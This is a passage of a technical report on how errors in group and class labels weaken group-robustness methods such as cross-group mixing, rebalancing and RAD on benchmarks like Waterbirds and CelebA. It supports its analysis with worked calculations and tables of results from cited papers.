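A group-label error records the wrong shortcut attribute for a sample, such as its background. Cross-group mixing may then pair two images with the same background, but the class label of the blend is still correct. A class-label error may make the blend's class label wrong as well.

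### How random errors dilute the minority

Suppose that each attribute label is wrong with probability p, regardless of the class or the true attribute. Take 1,000 waterbirds, 950 on water and 50 on land, and let p be 10%. On average, the records look like this:

| True background | Recorded as land | Recorded as water |
|---|---|---|
| Land (minority) | 45 | 5 |
| Water (majority) | 95 | 855 |

Only 45 of the 140 waterbirds labelled as on land, or 32%, are actually on land. Nine out of ten labels are right, but there are 19 times as many majority images as minority images, so most of the images labelled minority belong to the majority.

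If m is the minority's share of the class, the precision of the minority label is

a = m(1 − p) / (m(1 − p) + (1 − m)p)

When the error rate equals the minority's share, the two terms in the denominator are equal and precision is exactly 50%. For a 5% minority, this happens at an error rate of only 5%.

Cross-group mixing pairs each of the 140 images recorded as land with one of the 860 recorded as water. About 32% of these pairs combine different backgrounds, 67% join two waterbirds on water, and fewer than 1% join two waterbirds on land. Random same-class pairing would combine different backgrounds 9.5% of the time, so the faulty labels are still better than none.

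When two majority images are blended, the class label is still correct because both birds are waterbirds, but the link between water and waterbirds remains intact. Minority images now supply only 16.4% of the blended material, or (45/140 + 5/860)/2, instead of half.

### The Gaussian example with errors

In the linear model, cross-group mixing with correct group labels reaches a worst-group accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 57.7% for ordinary training. The next table shows the effect of adding random group-label errors to the same example, where minority samples make up 5% of each class, mixing ratios are uniform and data is unlimited. The accuracies were calculated for this report.

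| Error rate p | Precision of the minority label | Minority share of blended material | Worst group, mixing | Worst group, rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| 5% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| 10% | 32.1% | 16.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| 20% | 17.4% | 9.3% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 57.7% | 57.7% |

To check the mixing column, let b be the share of true minority images among those labelled majority, and let s = (a + b)/2 be the minority share of the blended material. The errors do not affect the bird feature, but the background now differs between the class averages by 1 − 2s of its full amount. With u = 2a − 1 and v = 2b − 1, the background adds

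V = 2/3 + uv/3 − (u + v)²/4

to the variance within each class, and the noise in each feature has variance 2/3. The size of the background's weight relative to the bird's is therefore

c = (1 − 2s) × (2/3) / (2/3 + V)

and accuracy on the minority groups is Φ((1 − c)/√(1 + c²)). For p = 10%, s is 0.164, V is 0.332 and c is 0.449, which gives Φ(0.502), or 69.2%.

When 50% of the group labels are wrong, they are no better than chance, so mixing combines random pairs of images from the same class. This reduces the noise and the background variation by the same factor, and the resulting classifier is the same as one trained without mixing.

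The first few group-label errors do the most harm. Mixing loses more than nine points when the error rate rises from zero to 5%, and about five when it rises from 20% to 50%. Even a 1% error rate lowers its performance by more than two points, which is as large as many of the differences between competing methods.

Errors also do more damage when the minority is smaller. The next table keeps the error rate at 5% and varies the minority's share of each class.

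| Minority share of class | Precision | Ordinary training | Mixing, 5% errors | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.6% | 72.4% | 81.5% | 22% |
| 5% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 74.7% | 36% |
| 1% | 16.1% | 51.7% | 61.4% | 70% |

As the minority group shrinks, there are fewer minority images, but the number of majority images wrongly labelled as minority hardly changes. The method is therefore most vulnerable to labelling errors when the minority group is small, which is also when ordinary training performs worst and the method could help most.

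### Missed minority images and false ones

Random errors mislabel majority images as minority and minority images as majority, but annotators and methods that guess group labels often make mostly one of these errors. The next table again uses a class with 950 majority and 50 minority images and assumes unlimited data in these proportions.

| Labelling errors in each class | Precision | Recall | Pairs with different backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy |
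|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% |
| 25 minority images missed | 100% | 50% | 97.4% | 83.7% |
| 25 majority images marked as minority | 66.7% | 100% | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| 95 majority images marked as minority | 34.5% | 100% | 34.5% | 69.8% |

When the group labels miss half of the minority images, performance drops by less than half a point. The 25 minority images that remain are all correctly labeled, and almost every image they are mixed with is a real majority image. With limited data, the missing labels do further harm because the method has half as many minority images to draw on and repeats each one twice as often. In Waterbirds, for example, it would have to use 28 images of waterbirds on land instead of 56.

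Marking 25 majority images as minority spoils a third of the pairs and lowers accuracy by almost six points, to 69.8%. This case, in the last row of the table, includes the false minority images produced by 10% random errors but not the five minority images marked as majority. Random errors in both directions gave 69.2%, so nearly all of the drop comes from majority images marked as minority.

Precision therefore matters more than recall for cross-group mixing. A method that finds 48 of the 50 minority images has a precision of only 34% if it also marks 95 majority images as minority. A method that marks only the images with the most confident guesses may work better, as long as it marks enough of them to make varied blends.

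### Dropping and weighting under the same errors

The best evidence on group-label errors concerns rebalancing. Stromberg and colleagues prove what happens to dropping majority samples and to weighting the loss when each attribute label is wrong with probability p. They use the parallelogram model with squared error, unlimited data, and orthogonal class and attribute differences. Their theorem states that

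WGA(ordinary) ≤ WGA(dropping, p) = WGA(weighting, p)

where WGA is worst-group accuracy. Both remedies get steadily worse as p rises from 0 to ½, and at ½ they are no better than ordinary training. Ordinary training itself does not change, because it never uses the attribute labels.

The proof rests on counting images. If each minority group makes up a share π₀ of all the data, annotators record its share as

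π₀⁽ᵖ⁾ = (1 − p)π₀ + p(½ − π₀)

Rebalancing makes the recorded groups equal, but the true minority groups each end up with a share of only

(1 − p)π₀ / (4π₀⁽ᵖ⁾) + pπ₀ / (4(½ − π₀⁽ᵖ⁾))

When π₀ = 2.5% and p = 10%, each minority group's recorded share is 7%, and its true share after rebalancing is 8.2% instead of the intended 25%. The proof then proceeds as it would for ordinary training on data with that true share.

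Stromberg and colleagues did not test or analyse mixing, but part of their result applies to it. Two minority groups with 8.2% each make up 16.4% of the data, the same as the minority share of the blended material under cross-group mixing. The two shares are equal for every p and π₀ because both methods give each recorded group half of the weight in each class. Mixing therefore loses its balance at the same rate as dropping and weighting.

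The exact tie between methods does not hold in the Gaussian example, because blending changes how much the background varies within a class. Mixing does worse than rebalancing at every error rate between 0% and 50%, but by less than one point. The theorem does not cover whether blending helps a full network cope with wrong labels, for instance by making them harder to memorise.

### Experiments by error rate

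Stromberg and colleagues then tested this on real datasets. They trained a network on each training set, flipped some of the attribute labels in half of the validation data, and refitted the network's last layer on that half. They used the other half, with its correct labels, to choose settings. They repeated this with ten random sets of flipped labels at each error rate.

They compared dropping and weighting with their own method, RAD (regularized annotation of domains), which refits without attribute labels. RAD first trains a linear classifier on the network's features with a strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty makes the classifier rely on a few features, which tend to be the shortcut. RAD then treats every sample that this classifier gets wrong as a minority sample and refits the last layer with extra weight on those samples.

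The table gives worst-group accuracies for weighting at four error rates. Dropping stayed within two points of weighting throughout.

| Dataset | Ordinary refitting | Weighting, 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 91.8% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 44.3% | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.4% | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
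| Waterbirds | 87.4% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.6% |

Errors in the group labels make almost no difference on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but these results don't show that group labels on an unbalanced training set can safely contain errors. Bird and background are already unrelated in the Waterbirds validation images, so mislabelling some backgrounds cannot reintroduce the correlation. The two attribute values in this version of CivilComments are also fairly balanced.

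On CelebA, weighting still reaches 78.7% with 20% errors in the attribute labels, far better than the linear model would suggest. Much of the remaining gain comes from balancing the classes, which attribute errors do not affect. Weighting by class alone scored 73.9%. Correct group labels added 12.2 points to that, and 20% errors removed about 60% of those points.

In the same comparison, weighting lost more of its benefit on the dataset with the smaller minority. With 5% errors, it lost 29% of what the group labels had added on CelebA and 55% on MultiNLI. Blond men are 6% of the blond class in the CelebA validation data, while only about 2% of the MultiNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first contain a negation word. Two datasets can't establish a trend, but the calculation predicts a difference in this direction.

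Stromberg and colleagues state in their abstract that RAD outperforms methods that use group labels "even with only 5% noise". Their tables only partly support this. RAD beats both dropping and weighting at 10% noise and above on CelebA and MultiNLI, and at 15% and above on Colored MNIST. At 5%, either dropping or weighting still beats RAD on each of these datasets. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, RAD is slightly ahead even with no noise.

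The comparison also slightly favours RAD, because the researchers tuned the extra weight RAD gives to its minority but set the other method's weights from the recorded group sizes. When the group labels are wrong, those weights are too small for the true minority, and tuning them might have recovered some of the lost performance.

### Mixing with imperfect groups

No published experiment appears to have trained LISA or a similar mixing method on deliberately corrupted attribute labels. The closest evidence comes from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024), which trained LISA on groups guessed in several ways.

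Their own method, GIC (group inference via data comparison), trains a small classifier to predict the shortcut attribute. It needs a second dataset with different group proportions, which can be the validation set or unlabelled test images. The classifier's output must satisfy two conditions:

1. It agrees closely with the class label in the training data.
2. Its relation to the class differs as much as possible between the two datasets.

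The bird satisfies only the first condition, because a waterbird is a waterbird in both datasets. The background satisfies both conditions if the proportions differ.

The table shows worst-group accuracy when the groups are guessed in one of three ways and training then uses either LISA's mixing or repetition of minority samples. EI is the guessing step of EIIL. The last row repeats LISA's 2022 results with annotated groups.

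| Source of groups | Waterbirds, mixing | Waterbirds, repetition | CelebA, mixing | CelebA, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of an ordinary network | 82.1% | 83.8% | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| EI | 85.7% | 81.3% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| GIC | 86.3% | 84.1% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Annotations | 89.2% | – | 89.3% | – |

Repetition scores slightly higher than mixing on both datasets with the crudest guesses, but mixing scores about two points higher with GIC's guesses. This could mean that mixing benefits more from accurate groups than repetition does, which the linear model would not predict. But the repetition scores with the crudest guesses come from Just Train Twice, which tuned repetition for that kind of guess, so the top row may make repetition look better than it is.

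The results don't show how accuracy varies with error rate. Han and Zou show precision and recall only as a chart, and the guessing methods differ in which images they get wrong as well as in how many. According to the paper, GIC's precision was higher than the other two methods' on almost every dataset, and its recall was always above 60%.

Han and Zou also argue that some errors help mixing. GIC's mistakes follow clear patterns. On CelebA, 91.7% of the faces it put in the wrong group were short-haired women whom it classed as men. On Waterbirds, 71.3% of the mistakes were water scenes with many land features, such as branches and greenery, that it classed as land. Blending a long-haired blond woman with a short-haired one varies hair length. The annotations would also allow blending her with a long-haired blond man, which would not vary it.

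This is plausible if the network relies more on hair length than on gender as its shortcut. The recorded attribute would then be correct but would describe the wrong shortcut. Han and Zou point out that the same mistakes are harmful for repetition, because they add more blond women to a group meant for blond men.

The evidence that such errors improve mixing is weak. Han and Zou suggest that the errors may explain why GIC with mixing did better than LISA with annotated groups. But GIC did better only on CelebA, by 0.1 points, where LISA's standard deviation was 1.1. LISA was ahead by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on Colored MNIST, and the two were level on CivilComments. A fair test would compare GIC's errors with the same number of random ones.

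### When the class label is wrong

A class-label error moves a sample into the wrong group even if its background label is correct. If someone labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, the dataset records it as a waterbird on land. Most samples belong to majority groups, so most class-label errors move a sample into a minority group.

Suppose there are 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds, 5% of each class is in its minority group, and 10% of the class labels are wrong. The group labeled as waterbirds on land then contains 45 real ones and 95 landbirds. Its precision is 32%, the same as with 10% group-label errors, but here the other 68% have the wrong class label.

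A method that infers the groups also tends to assign such a landbird to the minority group. It then blends the landbird with a waterbird on water and labels the result "waterbird". Landbirds make up 10% of the material labeled "waterbird" in ordinary training, but 34% of the blended material.

When class labels are faulty, mixing reduces the average difference between the classes in the bird feature to 32% of its true size, compared with 80% in ordinary training on the same labels. Group-label errors do not change this difference. Class-label errors are worse in this sense because they weaken the evidence the classifier is supposed to use.

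With unlimited data, the linear classifier would still reach a worst-group accuracy of 77.5% in the Gaussian example, higher than the 69.2% for 10% group-label errors. The worst groups would be the majority groups, because in the blends labelled "waterbird" more land goes with more landbird, and the classifier compensates by treating land as a mild sign of a waterbird. But when there are few minority images, a difference shrunk to less than a third of its true size can easily disappear in sampling noise. A network can also memorise the false labels.

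Experiments with other methods show how much damage label errors can do. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) randomly flipped class labels in the data used to refit the last layer. SELF refits the last layer only on samples the original network got wrong. END is an alternative designed for wrong class labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

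| Method | Waterbirds, 0% errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting, correct attribute labels | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 81.1% |
| RAD after correcting class labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 82.3% |

SELF's 7.6% is far worse than guessing. The original network classifies most birds correctly, so most of the samples it appears to get wrong are mislabelled. Refitting the last layer on only those samples teaches it to give the opposite answer.

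RAD keeps all the samples but gives the marked ones extra weight. If it marks every mislabelled sample, those samples outweigh the rest once the extra weight exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the fraction of samples that are mislabelled. At 20% errors, this threshold is 4. Stromberg and colleagues tried weights from 5 to 20 in their earlier experiments on Waterbirds, all above 4, so the extra weight on mislabelled samples probably explains the collapse.

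Cross-group mixing has some protection against mistaken group labels because the presumed minority supplies, on average, half of the blended material. Mislabelled images in that group can therefore cancel the effect of the correctly labelled ones but not outweigh it. SelecMix would lose this protection because it gives the presumed minority image 75% of the blend, whereas InterpoLL gives it only 25%. None of these experiments tests this reasoning.

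Weighting with correct attribute labels performs well by comparison. The damage therefore comes mostly from treating mistakes as a sign that a sample belongs to the minority group, and less from the false labels themselves.

### Telling rare samples from mislabelled ones

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Lee et al., 2022) reports that, on Waterbirds and CelebA, even 10% class-label errors harmed methods that select high-loss samples. It proposes END (entropy-based debiasing), which instead selects samples about which a model is unsure.

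A waterbird on land gives conflicting evidence, so the model's prediction is uncertain whatever the label. A landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird gives clear evidence against its label, so the prediction is confident but the loss is high. Oh and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that mislabelled samples are no more common among the most uncertain samples than in the data as a whole. They are more common among samples with a high loss.

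This is harder with neural networks, because they memorise false labels and tend to be overconfident. END therefore trains the model that selects samples with a loss that is less sensitive to mislabelled ones. It also penalises overconfidence and uses a Bayesian network to estimate uncertainty. It then trains a second model with the selected samples repeated, as Just Train Twice does. Its accuracy on Waterbirds hardly falls as label errors increase, but it starts about eight points below RAD. The selected samples could also be used as partners for mixing, though the paper doesn't try this.

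### Correcting the labels

The method in the last row of the table above is simpler. Before refitting, Stromberg and colleagues find each sample's nearest neighbours in the network's features and replace its class label with the majority label among them. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and all 11 nearest neighbours truly belong to the same class, the majority label is wrong only about 1% of the time. Using more neighbours helps when more labels are wrong.

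One round of voting corrected most of the errors and raised RAD from 50.7% to 89.9% on Waterbirds when 20% of the group labels were wrong. The experiment assumes a network trained on correct labels, which is unlikely if the errors come from the same source as the rest of the training data. The paper cites evidence that wrong labels harm features less than they harm the final layer.

The same neighbour vote should work poorly for group labels. A trained network pulls images of the same class close together, but nothing forces it to separate waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. In the extreme case where a waterbird's neighbours were drawn at random from its class, about 95% of them would be on water, and the vote would relabel nearly the whole minority group as majority. Stromberg and colleagues advise against it for the similar reason that groups form looser clusters than classes do.

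*Noise-Aware Generalization* (2026) uses domain labels to find class-label errors. It reports that such errors make methods for handling new domains largely ineffective. A mislabelled sample can be hard to spot among images from its own domain but often stands out when compared with images from other domains. Using this comparison improves performance by up to 12.5% over seven datasets, but the method is of little use if the domain labels are in doubt.

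Checking group labels by hand is promising because only majority images mislabeled as minority do serious damage. With 10% random errors in Waterbirds, about 670 of the 4,795 training images would have a minority label. Rechecking just those and moving the false ones back to the majority would restore precision to 100%, with recall at 90%. In the Gaussian example, this brings worst-group accuracy back to about 84%. Checking a sample of 100 images labeled as minority would give a fair estimate of the precision.

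### A clean validation set, or no group labels

Errors in the training group labels do less harm if a small validation set has correct ones. That set can be used to check whether worst-group accuracy is improving, whereas with wrong labels the measured "worst group" would consist largely of majority images. Han and Zou measured the benefit of such a set when training LISA on guessed groups. Stopping training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, rather than at a fixed time, added 2.5 to 8.6 points across four datasets.

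The remaining option is to ignore the group labels in training, as RAD does. When the labels are correct, RAD scores 2.6 points lower on CelebA and 5.8 points lower on MultiNLI than the better of dropping and weighting, but no lower on Waterbirds or CivilComments. Once 10% of the labels are wrong, RAD has closed the gap on CelebA and MultiNLI. Stromberg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the group labels is safest when their accuracy is in doubt.

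That advice assumes that the class labels are correct, and RAD can fail completely when they aren't. RAD also still needs some annotation, since its settings were chosen using the half of the validation data whose group labels were correct.
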